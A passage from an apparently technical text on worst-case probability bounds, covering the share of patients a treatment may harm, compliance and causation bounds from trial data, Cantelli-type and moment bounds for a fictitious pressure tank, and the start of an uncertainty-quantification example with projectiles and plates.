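Suppose a blood marker, recorded before treatment, divides the patients into two equal groups. Among patients with the marker, 40% survive without treatment and 50% survive with it. All the others survive either way. The overall survival rates are still 0.70 and 0.75, but the upper probability of harm falls to 0.20. The treatment harms nobody without the marker, since nobody in that group dies. It can harm at most 40% of those with the marker, since only 40% of them would survive without treatment. Averaging 0 and 0.40 over the two groups gives 0.20.

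In the pooled worst case, every patient who died under treatment would have survived without it. A quarter of all patients die under treatment, and the split by marker shows that all of them have the marker. Only a fifth of all patients have the marker and would survive untreated, so at least 5% of all patients die either way. There are now eight worlds, one for each combination of group and kind. The certificate has multipliers of 1 on "has the marker and survives untreated", with probability 0.20, and on "lacks the marker and dies treated", with probability 0.

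Splitting the patients into groups never widens the range, but it doesn't always lower the upper bound. Suppose instead that treatment changes survival from 0.8 to 0.6 in one half of the patients and from 0.6 to 0.9 in the other. The pooled rates are the same as before, and the upper bound stays at 0.25 because death under treatment is the smaller of the two caps in both groups. The lower bound rises from 0 to 0.10, since treatment lowers survival by 20 points in the first group. The upper bound falls only if different caps are smaller in different groups, as they were with the marker.

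Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, takes the splitting as far as the data permit. Let $x$ be everything recorded about a person beforehand, and let $\mu_0(x)$ and $\mu_1(x)$ be the probabilities of a good outcome without and with the treatment for people with that record. The share harmed then lies between

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \mu_0(x)-\mu_1(x))\big]\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\min(\mu_0(x),\ 1-\mu_1(x))\big],$$

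and Kallus proves that the data support no narrower range. The range shrinks to a single number only if, for almost every record, the outcome is certain under one of the two options. In a simulation with seven recorded characteristics, it went from 0 to 0.5 when they predicted nothing to a single point at 0.25 when they predicted a great deal.

Kallus also applied the formula to a French experiment that compared standard unemployment benefits, publicly run counselling and privately run counselling. A good outcome was a job within six months. Moving people from private to public counselling slightly raised the average outcome, so a policymaker might have made the change, especially if it also saved money. Without the participants' characteristics, the lower bound on the share harmed by this change was 0. With them, although they were only weakly informative, the lower bound and its lower confidence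 limit were both above 0. The same happened for moves from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. Each change must therefore have harmed some people, although the formula can't identify them.

The formula requires estimating which cap is tighter for each record. Both caps are valid for every record, so choosing the looser one gives a bound that is higher than necessary but still true. In a randomised trial the investigators set the assignment probabilities themselves, and Kallus shows that the estimated upper bound then remains valid in large samples even if the model of outcomes is wrong.

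### Response types

A *response type* specifies how a person would react to every possible assignment. The four kinds of patient are the response types for a treatment with two options and an outcome with two values. In general, each type is a world, and each frequency that investigators observe is the total probability of the types that would produce that observation. The frequencies are therefore linear assessments for any treatment and any number of outcomes.

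*Nonparametric bounds for vaccine effects in randomized trials* (2025) sets out the primal program for vaccine trials, with equalities in place of upper bounds:

$$\text{maximise}\ \ c^{\top}q\quad\text{subject to}\quad Rq=p,\quad \mathbf{1}^{\top}q=1,\quad q\ge 0.$$

Here $q$ lists the unknown probabilities of the types and $p$ the observed frequencies. An entry of $R$ is 1 if the type would produce the observation and 0 otherwise. For the probability of harm, $c$ is 1 for harmed types and 0 for the rest. If the trial is small, one can replace each equality with a range, and the program stays linear.

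### Trials in which people do not take what they are assigned

Patients in trials often skip the treatment they are assigned. Those who skip it may be sicker or healthier than the rest, so comparing takers with non-takers mixes the effect of the treatment with differences between the patients. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl (1997), in *Bounds on Treatment Effects from Studies with Imperfect Compliance*, bound the effect by assuming only that the assignment is random and that it affects the outcome only through the treatment actually taken.

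A response type now has two parts. The first is whether a person takes the treatment never, always, only if assigned to it, or only if not assigned to it. The second is the person's kind from the first table. Each part has four options, so there are 16 types. Each arm of the trial gives four frequencies, one for each combination of taking or not taking the treatment and surviving or dying. Each frequency is the sum of four type probabilities. For example, the people who are assigned the treatment, take it and die either always take it or take it only if assigned, and are either harmed by it or doomed to die either way. Balke and Pearl's objective is the average effect, which is the share helped minus the share harmed.

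The vitamin A example comes from a trial that assigned 450 villages in northern Sumatra either to receive vitamin A capsules for children or to serve as controls, with no capsules.

| Assignment | Took vitamin A | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | no | 74 (0.0064) | 11,514 (0.9936) |
| Vitamin A | no | 34 (0.0028) | 2,385 (0.1972) |
| Vitamin A | yes | 12 (0.0010) | 9,663 (0.7990) |

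The program bounds the average effect on survival between −0.1946 and 0.0054, so giving vitamin A to every child could cause as many as 19.5 extra deaths per 100 children or prevent about half a death per 100. In this trial the bounds are easy to derive by hand. The control arm shows that a share of 0.9936 survives if no child takes vitamin A. In the treatment arm, a share of 0.7990 took it and survived, 0.0010 took it and died, and 0.2000 did not take it. If every child had taken it, that last group could all have survived or all have died. Survival would therefore lie between 0.7990 and 0.9990, and subtracting 0.9936 gives the two bounds.

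Nearly all of the width comes from the fifth of children who never took the capsules. Maximizing the share of children harmed gives an upper probability of 0.1982, and 0.1972 of that is children who went without vitamin A and lived. In the worst case, vitamin A would have killed every one of them. The same data give a much tighter bound for children who took the capsules. Any of them whom vitamin A harmed must be among the 12 who died, out of 9,675, so it harmed at most 0.12% of them. Because randomization made the two arms alike, deaths among control children who would have taken the capsules are $0.0064-0.0028=0.0036$ of the arm. About 0.45% of such children therefore died without vitamin A, compared with 0.12% of those who took it.

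Levis, Bonvini and colleagues add recorded characteristics to Balke and Pearl's bounds in *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables*. They use bounds because estimating the average effect as a single number requires strong, untestable structural assumptions.

### Whether a drug caused a particular death

Courts ask whether a drug harmed a particular person, and the answer depends on what happened to that person as well as on the trial data. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl 2013, first published in 2000) bounds the probability of necessity, which is the probability that a person who took the drug and died would have survived without it. There are eight possible worlds, because each of the four kinds of patient is divided by whether the person would choose the drug if left alone. Trial data constrain the probabilities of the four kinds, while records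 of what people do outside the trial give the probabilities of combinations of choice and outcome.

Their example uses made-up data, with 1,000 people in each column:

| | Trial, drug | Trial, no drug | Chose the drug | Chose no drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Survived | 984 | 986 | 998 | 972 |

Mr. A chose the drug and died. The manufacturer points out that the drug barely raised the death rate in the trial, from 1.4% to 1.6%. If choosing the drug had nothing to do with a person's prospects, the trial data alone would bound the probability of necessity between 0.125 and 1. The lower bound is 1 minus the inverse of the relative risk, so it exceeds one half when the relative risk exceeds 2. This is why courts have used a relative risk above 2 as a test for "more probable than not".

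Together, the two sources give a probability of necessity of exactly 1. According to the trial, 1.4% of people would die without the drug. Outside the trial, 28 of 2,000 people, also 1.4%, chose no drug and died. They account for everyone who would die without the drug, so none of the people who chose it would have died without it. The drug therefore caused Mr. A's death.

This certainty depends on two figures agreeing exactly. If 26 non-users had died instead of 28, the two drug users who died might both have died anyway, and the bound for Mr. A would be vacuous, ranging from 0 to 1. If 29 had died, deaths among non-users alone would exceed the number of people in the whole population who would die without the drug, and the assessments would incur sure loss. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that they contrived the numbers and that the result assumes no sampling error. Real samples of this size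 would be too small to distinguish the three cases.

The program also puts the share of people whom the drug harms between 0.2% and 1.6%. The trial alone gives the same bounds, so here the outside records help only with questions about particular people, such as Mr. B, who is alive, has not taken the drug and is considering it. His risk is between 0.2% and 3.1%. The death rates among people who chose the drug (0.2%) and people who got it in the trial (1.6%) don't measure his risk, because he belongs to a group that the trial never isolated, survivors who chose to go without. If the drug can never prevent a death, two of the eight worlds drop out and his risk is exactly 0.2%.

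Before Kallus, Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of `Probabilities of Causation'*, also narrowed these ranges without further assumptions by computing Tian and Pearl's bounds separately for each group of similar people and combining them.

### How the number of types grows

Any solver can easily handle sixteen types, but the number grows extremely fast as variables are added. In a causal graph of such a problem, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. If a yes/no variable has $k$ direct causes, each also yes/no, those causes can take $2^k$ combinations of values, so the variable has $2^{2^k}$ possible response types. For $k$ from 1 to 5, this is 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and more than four billion. The total for the graph is the product of these numbers over all variables that may share a hidden cause.

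Many of these types look the same in any data that a study collects. In the 16-type program, a study observes only what happens to never-takers without the treatment, so a never-taker who would die if treated looks the same as one who would live. Merging such types reduces 16 to 12. The upper bound on harm stays the same if a merged group counts as harmful whenever any member does, because the worst case can put all of the group's probability on that member.

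Shridharan and Iyengar (2023), in *Scalable Computation of Causal Bounds*, show how to build the merged program directly, without ever listing the original types. These are four of their seven test problems:

| Problem | Response types | Merged groups | When a solver can handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4.2 million | 71,000 | with or without merging |
| A | 130 million | 2,300 | only after merging |
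| G | 3.0 × 10²³ | 9,200 | only after merging |
| D | 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ | 9.4 million | not even after merging |

For problems like D, they offer a quick approximate method. The worst case it finds may be lower than the true one, so a safety bound from it would still need a dual certificate.

They also found a large class of problems whose bounds can be computed without a solver. Suppose several treatments affect one outcome, hidden causes may link them all, and every recorded background variable influences the outcome. For people with background $c$, the probability of a good outcome under a treatment plan $t$ lies between $P(t,\text{good}\mid c)$ and $1-P(t,\text{bad}\mid c)$. The width of this range is the share of these people who did not follow the plan, which is also why the vitamin A bounds were wide.

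#### Formulas that cover every data set

Solving the program gives two numbers for one data set, while its dual gives a formula that covers all data sets. The dual's constraints depend only on the types and the original objective, and the observed frequencies appear only in the quantity it minimises. Its corners are therefore the same for every trial of the same design. Each corner certifies an upper bound, and the smallest of these is the best bound. Balke wrote a program to list the corners, which Tian and Pearl used for their bounds. Sachs and colleagues extended the method to a large class of graphs in *A General Method for Deriving Tight Symbolic Bounds on Causal Effects* (2020). Their software, causaloptim, replaces Balke's code, in which listing the corners was the main bottleneck. *Accessible Computation of Tight Symbolic Bounds on Causal Effects* (2022) describes the older code as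 struggling with anything but very simple settings.

Part of that bottleneck is unavoidable. In *Fundamental Limits and Optimal Methods for Sharp Analytical Causal Bounds*, Boushehrian, Badri and colleagues (2026) proved that when the outcome in Balke and Pearl's trial takes $n$ values instead of two, any exact formula for the average effect needs a number of terms that grows exponentially with $n$. For $n$ from 2 to 6, it needs 8, 52, 260, 1,156 and 4,868 terms. Their code writes the terms down directly and was more than 1,000 times faster than causaloptim at $n=6$. This exponential growth affects only the formula. The linear program for a single trial with six outcome values has 144 types and 24 frequencies, and any solver finishes it at once.

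Simple formulas exist when everyone takes the treatment they are assigned. For an outcome with $n$ values, Kallus's upper bound on the share harmed is the smallest of $n$ expressions. For probabilities of causation with many-valued treatments and outcomes, *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gave closed-form bounds without proving that they were the tightest possible. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, proved that they are, for trial data combined with outside records. The exponential growth that Boushehrian and colleagues found is for trials with imperfect compliance, so it is consistent with these results.

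#### Graphs that make the program nonlinear

A causal graph may include the assumption that two variables share no hidden cause. Their response types are then independent, and independence is not a linear constraint, as the three safeguards showed. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) gives a test on the graph for whether the program is still linear. Assuming that a treatment never makes anyone worse keeps the program linear, because it only sets the probability of some types to 0. For graphs that fail the test, Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues use polynomial programming, which is slower and in general NP-hard. Dropping the independence assumption instead keeps the program linear and the bounds valid, but they may be wider.

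*Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) recovers bounds on the share of people who respond to a treatment from an eight-variable program that needs only a causal order, not a complete causal graph. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) addresses which experiment could narrow the bounds most if run next. Its rules discard experiments that cannot help before solving anything. On 113 candidate experiments over small graphs, this cut the computing time from 2,240 seconds to 204.

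### The objection that the bounds are too wide

A fair criticism is that a range from 0 to 0.25 gives a doctor nothing to act on. Kallus makes a similar complaint about a website test in which half of the users click under either version. The change may harm anywhere from none to half of them, a range he calls "very crude and uninformative". Enrolling more patients would not narrow the range from 0 to 0.25, because its width does not depend on sample size.

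One alternative is to assume how the two outcomes are related, as *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) does for systems that learn treatment policies. The paper assumes a known statistical link between a patient's outcomes under two actions, with a correlation $\rho$ that the user sets in advance, and obtains a single harm rate for each type of patient. Suppose a treatment raises an average score by 1 and the standard deviation is 2 with or without it. Under the paper's formula for a normal distribution, the treatment harms 36% of patients if $\rho=0$, 13% if $\rho=0.9$ and 0.02% if $\rho=0.99$. The data contain no information about $\rho$. The paper acknowledges this and recommends trying a range of values, which again gives an interval, but one that depends on the chosen range.

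Many decisions need only one end of the range. In the French experiment, a lower bound above zero showed that a change with a favourable average effect left some people worse off. The upper bound is most useful where bad outcomes are rare, because a treatment cannot harm more people than have a bad outcome under it. If 1% of treated patients die, the treatment kills at most 1%, and this bound requires no groups or further assumptions. The bounds are weak for treatments like the fictitious one, where a quarter of treated patients die. In such cases, only better predictors of who will die can narrow them.

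Even in that case, rejecting the treatment because of the upper bound alone would be a mistake. In the distribution where it harms 25% of patients, it also helps 30%, and survival is 5 percentage points higher with treatment under every distribution in the credal set. If the treatment does cause some deaths, whether the extra survivors justify them is an ethical question.

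## The chance of crossing a danger limit, given a mean and a variance

Sometimes the assessed facts are averages of a physical quantity. A fictitious tank bursts if its pressure reaches 50 bar. The peak pressure during a batch has a mean of 20 bar and a standard deviation of 5 bar, and nobody has assessed anything else about it. A world is now a possible value of the next batch's peak pressure, which can be any number from 0 upwards, so no finite list covers all the worlds.

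With the mean alone, the upper probability of a burst is 20/50, or 0.4, by Markov's inequality, which also gave the bound on harm from the operator's average loss. Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, picture the problem as a seesaw that pivots at the mean. The task is to put as much of a lump of dough as possible at or beyond the limit while keeping the seesaw level. The dough on that side should sit exactly at the limit, where it has the least leverage, and the rest should sit at 0, where it has the most. For the tank, this means a probability of 0.4 at 50 bar and 0.6 at 0 bar. That distribution has a standard deviation of about 24.5 bar, nearly five times the assessed value.

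### Adding the variance

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Since the mean is 20, the second assessment says that $(x-20)^2$ has an average of 25, which is another linear constraint. Each unit of probability at 50 bar contributes 900 to that average, so a burst has probability at most 25/900, or 0.0278. This is Chebyshev's inequality. The bound can be improved slightly, because the rest of the probability must average below 20 to keep the mean at 20, and so it also contributes to the variance.

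Put probability $p$ at 50 and the rest at a single point $y$. The mean requires $30p=(1-p)(20-y)$, and substituting this into the variance gives

$$900p+(1-p)(20-y)^2=\frac{900p}{1-p}=25,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{25}{925}\approx 0.027.$$

The other point is $y = 20-25/30$, or about 19.17 bar. In this worst case, one batch in 37 bursts the tank and the other 36 peak at 19.17 bar.

The dual certificate for this bound is a parabola that is never below the harm indicator:

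$$g(x)=\left(\frac{x-19.17}{50-19.17}\right)^2.$$

The parabola is a square, so it is never negative. It equals 1 at 50 and rises from there. Its average is $(25+0.83^2)/30.83^2$, which is again 25/925. It touches the indicator at 19.17 and 50, the two pressures in the worst case.

Bertsimas and Popescu (1999), in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, trace this improvement on Chebyshev at least to a 1937 textbook by Uspensky, who set it as an exercise. They are surprised that later textbooks ignore it. It often goes by the name of Cantelli's inequality. For a mean $\mu$, a standard deviation $\sigma$ and a limit at distance $t$ above the mean, it is

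$$P(X\ge \mu+t)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+t^2}.$$

This bound doesn't depend on pressure being nonnegative, since both points of the worst case are positive. That constraint starts to matter when the standard deviation is large. The bound is 0.1 with a standard deviation of 10 and 0.31 with 20. At 24.5 it reaches Markov's 0.4 and stays there for larger standard deviations, because exceeding 0.4 would require a negative lower point.

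The form of the assessments matters if the operator has only ceilings. Suppose the ceilings are 20 on the mean and 425 on the average of $x^2$, which is the value that a mean of 20 and a variance of 25 imply. The upper probability is then 0.17, since a distribution with probability 0.17 at 50 bar and 0.83 at 0 bar meets both ceilings. Its mean is only 8.5, which leaves room for a much larger variance. A ceiling of 25 on the average of $(x-20)^2$ avoids this. Together with the ceiling on the mean it gives 0.027, because

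$$(x-19.17)^2\approx(x-20)^2+1.67\,(x-20)+0.69,$$

and both multipliers are positive.

### The answer from a normal distribution

A normal distribution with mean 20 bar and standard deviation 5 bar satisfies both assessments, apart from a 0.003% chance of negative pressure, and puts the probability of 50 bar or more at about one in a billion. The upper probability is 27 million times larger, and the whole difference comes from the normal distribution's assumed shape six standard deviations above the mean.

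About 110 independent batches without a burst would rule out a burst probability above 0.027 at the 95% level, so knowing the variance adds little for a plant that has run more batches than that without a burst. Supporting the probability from the normal distribution the same way would take about three billion batches.

With a short record, the estimated standard deviation may also be wrong. If the worst case were true, 20 batches would more often than not all peak at 19.17 bar, and the operator would estimate a standard deviation of 0. The bound of 0.027 requires the standard deviation of the whole distribution, including pressures the operator has not yet seen.

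### What changes when the worlds form a continuum

The primal program for the tank has one unknown for each possible pressure, so infinitely many, but only three constraints: the total, the mean and the average of $x^2$. Its dual has three unknowns, the coefficients of a parabola:

$$\text{minimise}\ a+20b+425c\quad\text{subject to}\quad a+bx+cx^2\ge 0\ \text{ for all }x\ge 0,\quad a+bx+cx^2\ge 1\ \text{ for all }x\ge 50.$$

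The dual now has infinitely many constraints. A parabola that meets them all still gives an upper bound, by the same chain of inequalities with integrals in place of sums. As with finite lists, it is enough to consider worst cases with few worlds, though these may only approach the upper probability.

For example, suppose the standard deviation were exactly 30 instead of 5. The upper probability would be 0.4, but no distribution would reach it. With a mean of 20, a distribution reaches 0.4 only if all its probability is at 0 and 50, which gives a standard deviation of 24.5. Distributions can still come arbitrarily close to 0.4, because a tiny probability at a very high pressure can raise the standard deviation to 30 while barely affecting the mean.

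The two programs can also have different values. Suppose the mean is 20 bar, the standard deviation is 0, and harm means a pressure strictly above 20 bar. The pressure is then certainly 20 bar, so the probability of harm is 0. But a parabola that is at least 1 at every pressure above 20 must also be at least 1 at 20, because it is continuous. The best provable bound is therefore 1, which makes the gap as large as possible.

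Either of two conditions rules out such a gap. Bertsimas and Popescu state the first, which goes back to work by Isii and Karlin in 1960. It requires that the assessed averages are not at the edge of what is possible, which for the tank means that the mean and standard deviation are both positive. The second condition concerns the worlds and the harm event. Hantoute, Kruger and López (2025), in *Strong duality in infinite convex optimization*, recall that strong duality extends to problems with finitely many unknowns whose constraints run over a closed, bounded range and vary suitably along it. A tank with a maximum possible pressure meets this condition if harm includes the limit itself, as in "50 bar or more", but not if the limit is strict, as in "above 20 bar".

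Hantoute and colleagues also give an example, due to Karney, in which the usual dual fails because there are infinitely many constraints. The problem is to minimise $u_2$ subject to $u_2\ge -1$, $u_1\le 0$ and $u_2\ge u_1/k$ for $k=3,4,5,\dots$ Since $u_1/k$ approaches 0 as $k$ grows, the constraints together force $u_2\ge 0$, and the minimum is 0. But any finite number of them allows $u_2=-1$, if $u_1$ is negative enough. The usual dual combines only finitely many constraints at a time, so the best lower bound it gives is −1. This gap between the two values exists even though some points satisfy every constraint with a fixed margin, which is the Slater condition that normally guarantees the values are equal. Hantoute and colleagues propose two duals with infinite sums, one of which adds a limit of the constraints as an extra term, and prove that both close the gap under the Slater condition.

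### The generalized moment problem

The tank is a case of the generalized moment problem, which is to find the largest possible average of one function given the averages of others. The given functions can be powers of a quantity (the averages of these powers are its *moments*) or indicators of events, as with the three safeguards. According to Bertsimas and Popescu, Chebyshev posed the problem for moments of a single quantity in 1874, and his student Markov solved it ten years later.

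Bertsimas and Popescu find out which versions of the problem a computer can solve quickly. One that it can solve has several quantities with known means, variances and covariances. If the harm region is convex, the upper probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+d^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance from the mean to the harm region, in standard deviations and adjusted for correlation. Finding $d$ is a convex optimisation problem. For the tank, $d=6$ and the bound is 1/37. If harm required two such tanks with uncorrelated pressures to reach 50 bar in the same batch, $d^2$ would be $36+36$ and the bound 1/73, or about 0.014. A lack of correlation therefore only halves the bound, since it is much weaker than independence.

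This formula allows negative values, so for pressures, which can't be negative, its bound may be higher than necessary but is never too low. With several quantities, the exact problem becomes NP-hard if they must be nonnegative or if third or higher moments are added, meaning that no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time.

### From infinitely many constraints to two matrices

For one quantity with any number of given moments, the upper probability of crossing the limit can be computed with a *semidefinite program*. This is like a linear program, except that some of the unknowns form a symmetric matrix $Q$ that must be positive semidefinite, meaning that $v^\top Qv$ is nonnegative for every vector $v$. Reliable solvers exist for these programs.

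The method replaces each infinite family of constraints with one algebraic identity. A polynomial in $x$ is nonnegative for all $x\ge 50$ exactly when substituting $x=50+t^2$ gives a polynomial in $t$ that is nonnegative for every $t$. Each real root of the new polynomial has even multiplicity, because the polynomial would change sign at a real root of odd multiplicity. The remaining roots come in conjugate pairs, so multiplying out the factors gives a sum of squares of polynomials. A polynomial of degree 4 is a sum of squares exactly when it equals $v^\top Qv$ for $v=(1,t,t^2)$ and some positive semidefinite $Q$.

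Matching the coefficients of each power of $t$ gives linear equations relating $Q$ to the parabola's coefficients $a$, $b$ and $c$. The condition for $x\ge 0$ works in the same way with $x=t^2$, so the dual program has three coefficients and two 3-by-3 matrices. With $k$ moments, the matrices are $k+1$ by $k+1$.

The tank's certificate is easy to check in this form. Written exactly, the parabola is $((6x-115)/185)^2$, and

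$$g(50+t^2)-1=\Big(1+\frac{6t^2}{185}\Big)^2-1=\frac{12}{185}\,t^2+\Big(\frac{6t^2}{185}\Big)^2.$$

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so the parabola is at least 1 at every pressure from 50 bar upwards. Expanding one expression is enough to check this for infinitely many worlds.

Bertsimas and Popescu's 2005 journal version considers several quantities and harm regions defined by polynomial inequalities. With several variables, some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. Requiring a sum of squares then excludes some valid certificates, so the bound may be higher than necessary.

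The severity of harm can be treated similarly. *A Conic Programming Approach to Generalized Tchebycheff Inequalities* (2002) covers averages of piecewise polynomials, such as the excess of the pressure over 50 bar, counted as 0 below the limit. For the tank, the largest possible average excess is

$$\tfrac12\big(\sqrt{925}-30\big)\approx 0.207\ \text{bar}.$$

The distribution with the largest average excess over the limit has a probability of only 0.0068 of a burst, but the burst happens at 80.4 bar. The distribution that makes bursts most frequent has an average excess of 0, because all its bursts occur exactly at the limit.

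### Why a grid can report too low a value

A simpler approach is to solve the ordinary linear program on a grid of pressures, say every 5 bar. The solver then considers only distributions on the grid. If the worst-case distribution puts probability between grid points, the reported maximum is too low, which is dangerous in a bound on harm.

The true worst case needs 19.17 bar, which is not a multiple of 5. The best distribution on the 5-bar grid has probability 6/42 at 15 bar, 35/42 at 20 and 1/42 at 50. It has the right mean and variance, and the solver reports 1/42, or 0.0238, instead of 0.0270. The corresponding dual solution is

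$$\frac{(x-15)(x-20)}{1050}.$$

This parabola passes the test at every grid point, but it is negative between 15 and 20, with a lowest value of −0.006 at 17.5. It is therefore not a certificate for the continuum.

The repair adds a constant that raises the parabola's lowest value to 0, then divides by the smallest value that the raised parabola takes in the harm region. Here the raised parabola is $(x-17.5)^2/1050$, which equals 1.006 at 50. Dividing gives $((x-17.5)/32.5)^2$, which meets every constraint and has an average of 0.0296. This bound is slightly too high, but it is proven. The table gives the results for several grids.

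| Grid spacing (bar) | Value reported on the grid | Bound after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0208 | 0.0408 |
| 7 | 0.0129 | 0.0296 |
| 5 | 0.0238 | 0.0296 |
| 1 | 0.0269 | 0.0271 |

The 7-bar grid does worst because the danger limit, 50 bar, is not one of its points. Its first harmful point is 56 bar, so the solver leaves out a burst at 50. The danger limit should always be a grid point.

The grid distribution belongs to the credal set, so the true upper probability lies between the two columns. If the gap is too wide, one can add the pressure at which the dual solution is lowest to the grid and solve again. Adding 17.5, 18.75 and 19.375 bar in turn to the 5-bar grid raises the grid value to 0.0256, 0.0267 and 0.0269. After the third addition, the repaired bound is 0.02704, within 0.0001 of the grid value.

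For a certificate more complicated than a parabola, the exact lowest point may be hard to find, but a bound on the curvature is enough. If the second derivative never exceeds $K$ in size and the grid spacing is $h$, a function that is nonnegative at two neighbouring grid points can dip at most $Kh^2/8$ below 0 between them. For the 5-bar grid, this again gives 0.006. The limit splits the range, so the check must treat the two sides separately. It must also cover pressures beyond the last grid point. A semidefinite solver's matrices match the coefficients only up to rounding error, and adding a small constant can also correct that if the range is bounded.

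### A simplex method for infinitely many dimensions

Recent work tries to avoid grids by solving the infinite program directly. The simplex method solves a linear program by moving from corner to corner of the feasible set, improving the objective at each step. Smith and Ryan (2026), in *A geometric simplex method in infinite-dimensional spaces*, extend it to a broad class of infinite-dimensional problems and prove that the objective values converge to the optimum. They do not guarantee that an iteration finishes in finite time, and they describe their goal as more conceptual than practical.

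The tank's dual program also doesn't meet their assumptions, which require every constraint that is not tight at a corner to have at least some fixed amount of slack. The best parabola is tight at 19.17 bar and 50 bar, but the slack in the constraints at 19.18, 19.171 and so on gets arbitrarily close to 0. Three tight constraints would normally determine the three coefficients at a corner, but here there are only two. The neighbouring constraints collectively supply the missing condition, that the parabola is flat where it touches 0. For one quantity, the semidefinite program is still the better tool because it handles this tangency without difficulty.

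### What a single peak and higher moments add

Only another assessment, not a better algorithm, can lower the true upper probability of 0.027. A common choice is to assume that the distribution has a single peak, with probabilities falling away on both sides. This excludes the worst case, which has two peaks, at 19.17 and 50 bar.

The assumption of a single peak also fits into a linear program if the position of the peak is known. Every distribution with a single peak at $m$ is a mixture of uniform distributions that each have one end at $m$, and possibly a point mass at $m$. The unknowns are then the weights in this mixture instead of the probabilities of individual pressures. If the position is unknown, one solves the program for every possible $m$ and takes the largest value.

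Vysočanskiĭ and Petunin (1982) proved in *On a Gauss inequality for the unimodal distributions* that a single-peaked quantity is at least $k\theta$ away from any reference point $x_0$ with probability at most $4/(9k^2)$ for all $k\ge 2$, where $\theta^2$ is the average squared distance from $x_0$. Without the single-peak assumption, the bound would be $1/k^2$. Pukelsheim shows that the three-sigma rule follows from the Vysočanskiĭ–Petunin inequality: a single-peaked quantity is three or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 4/81, just under 5%.

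These are two-sided statements, but the freedom to choose $x_0$ gives the one-sided version that the tank needs. With $x_0=19.17$, the average squared distance is 25.69 and the limit is 30.83 away, so $k^2=37$. The probability of a burst is therefore at most $4/(9\times 37)$, or 0.012. In general, $x_0=\mu-\sigma^2/t$ gives

$$P(X\ge\mu+t)\ \le\ \frac49\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+t^2}\qquad\text{for } t\ge\sqrt3\,\sigma,$$

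which is 4/9 of Cantelli's bound. Mercadier and Strobel (2021), in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications*, derive a one-sided inequality of this kind as a single-peaked counterpart to Cantelli's. The factor 4/9 does not apply close to the mean. For two-sided bounds, *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (2022) gives it from $k=\sqrt{8/3}$, about 1.63, and a weaker formula below that.

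The tank's upper bound of 0.012 cannot be lowered without another assessment. Suppose the peak pressure is 19.17 bar with probability 0.964, and is otherwise uniformly distributed between 19.17 and 65.42 bar. This distribution has the right mean and standard deviation. A third of the uniform part lies at or above 50 bar, so the probability of reaching 50 bar is exactly 0.012.

Mercadier and Strobel apply their inequality to Value-at-Risk, the loss that a bank exceeds only with some small probability. For the tank, the equivalent is the strength needed to keep the probability of a burst to 1%. This strength is 31.6 bar under a normal distribution, 53.0 bar under the single-peak assumption, and 69.7 bar using the mean and variance alone.

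Higher moments can lower the bound as well. A symmetric distribution has a third central moment of 0, meaning that the average of $(x-20)^3$ is 0. Adding only this fact gives an upper probability of 0.011, and its certificate is the cubic

$$\frac{x\,(x-20.43)^2}{50\,(50-20.43)^2}.$$

This cubic is a valid certificate only because pressure is never negative. For a quantity that could take any negative value, a cubic would be below 0 somewhere, and the third moment would not tighten the bound. In the worst case, the pressure has a 3.7% chance of never rising above 0 bar. If every batch reaches at least 10 bar, the bound falls to 0.006.

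If the fourth central moment is also no larger than the normal distribution's, 1,875, then Markov's inequality for $(x-20)^4$ gives at most $1875/30^4$.

| Assessments | Bound on the probability of a burst |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.027 |
| Mean, standard deviation and a single peak | 0.012 |
| Mean, standard deviation and a third central moment of 0 | 0.011 |
| Mean, standard deviation and a fourth central moment of at most 1,875 | 0.0023 |
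| Normal distribution | 0.000000001 |

Each of these extra facts matters for the rare high pressures that cause harm, which is where it is hardest to verify. A single peak is plausible while the tank works normally, but a stuck valve could produce a second peak at high pressures. An engineer who assumes a single peak because the recorded batches have one rules out a stuck valve without checking it.

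## A projectile and a plate: adding independence

The tank had one uncertain quantity, its peak pressure. Most machines have several, and a formula or simulation connects them with failure. Engineers may also believe that these quantities vary independently. For such cases, *optimal uncertainty quantification* finds the highest and lowest probability of failure over every pair of a system and a probability distribution that is consistent with the assessed facts. The system passes if the highest probability is within a regulator's limit and fails if the lowest is above it. Otherwise the facts are not enough to decide. Owhadi and colleagues, who proposed the method, illustrate it with an experiment at the California Institute of Technology in which a gun fires small steel balls at steel plates.

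### The inputs and the formula

The balls are 1.778 mm in diameter, and three inputs vary from shot to shot:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Plate thickness $h$ | 1.524 to 2.667 mm |
| Obliquity $\theta$, the angle between the ball's path and the perpendicular to the plate | 0 to 30° |
| Speed $v$ | 2.1 to 2.8 km/s |

A *surrogate model*, a cheap formula that stands in for the experiment, gives the area of the hole in square millimetres. Its seven constants come from a fit to 56 data points:

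$$H=10.39\left(\frac{h}{1.778}\right)^{0.4757}(\cos\theta)^{1.0275}\left[\tanh\left(\frac{v}{v_0}-1\right)\right]_+^{0.4682},\qquad v_0=0.5794\left(\frac{h}{(\cos\theta)^{0.4482}}\right)^{1.4004}.$$

The subscript $+$ replaces negative values with 0, so $v_0$ is the speed below which the ball makes no hole. This speed, the ballistic limit, is 2.289 km/s for the thickest plate hit head-on and rises with obliquity.

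Failure is defined from the gunner's point of view, so the harmful event is that the ball does not pierce the plate ($H=0$). A world is one combination of thickness, obliquity and speed. The assessments are the ranges of the three inputs, an average hole area between 5.5 and 7.5 mm², and independence between the inputs. Nobody has assessed the distribution of any single input.

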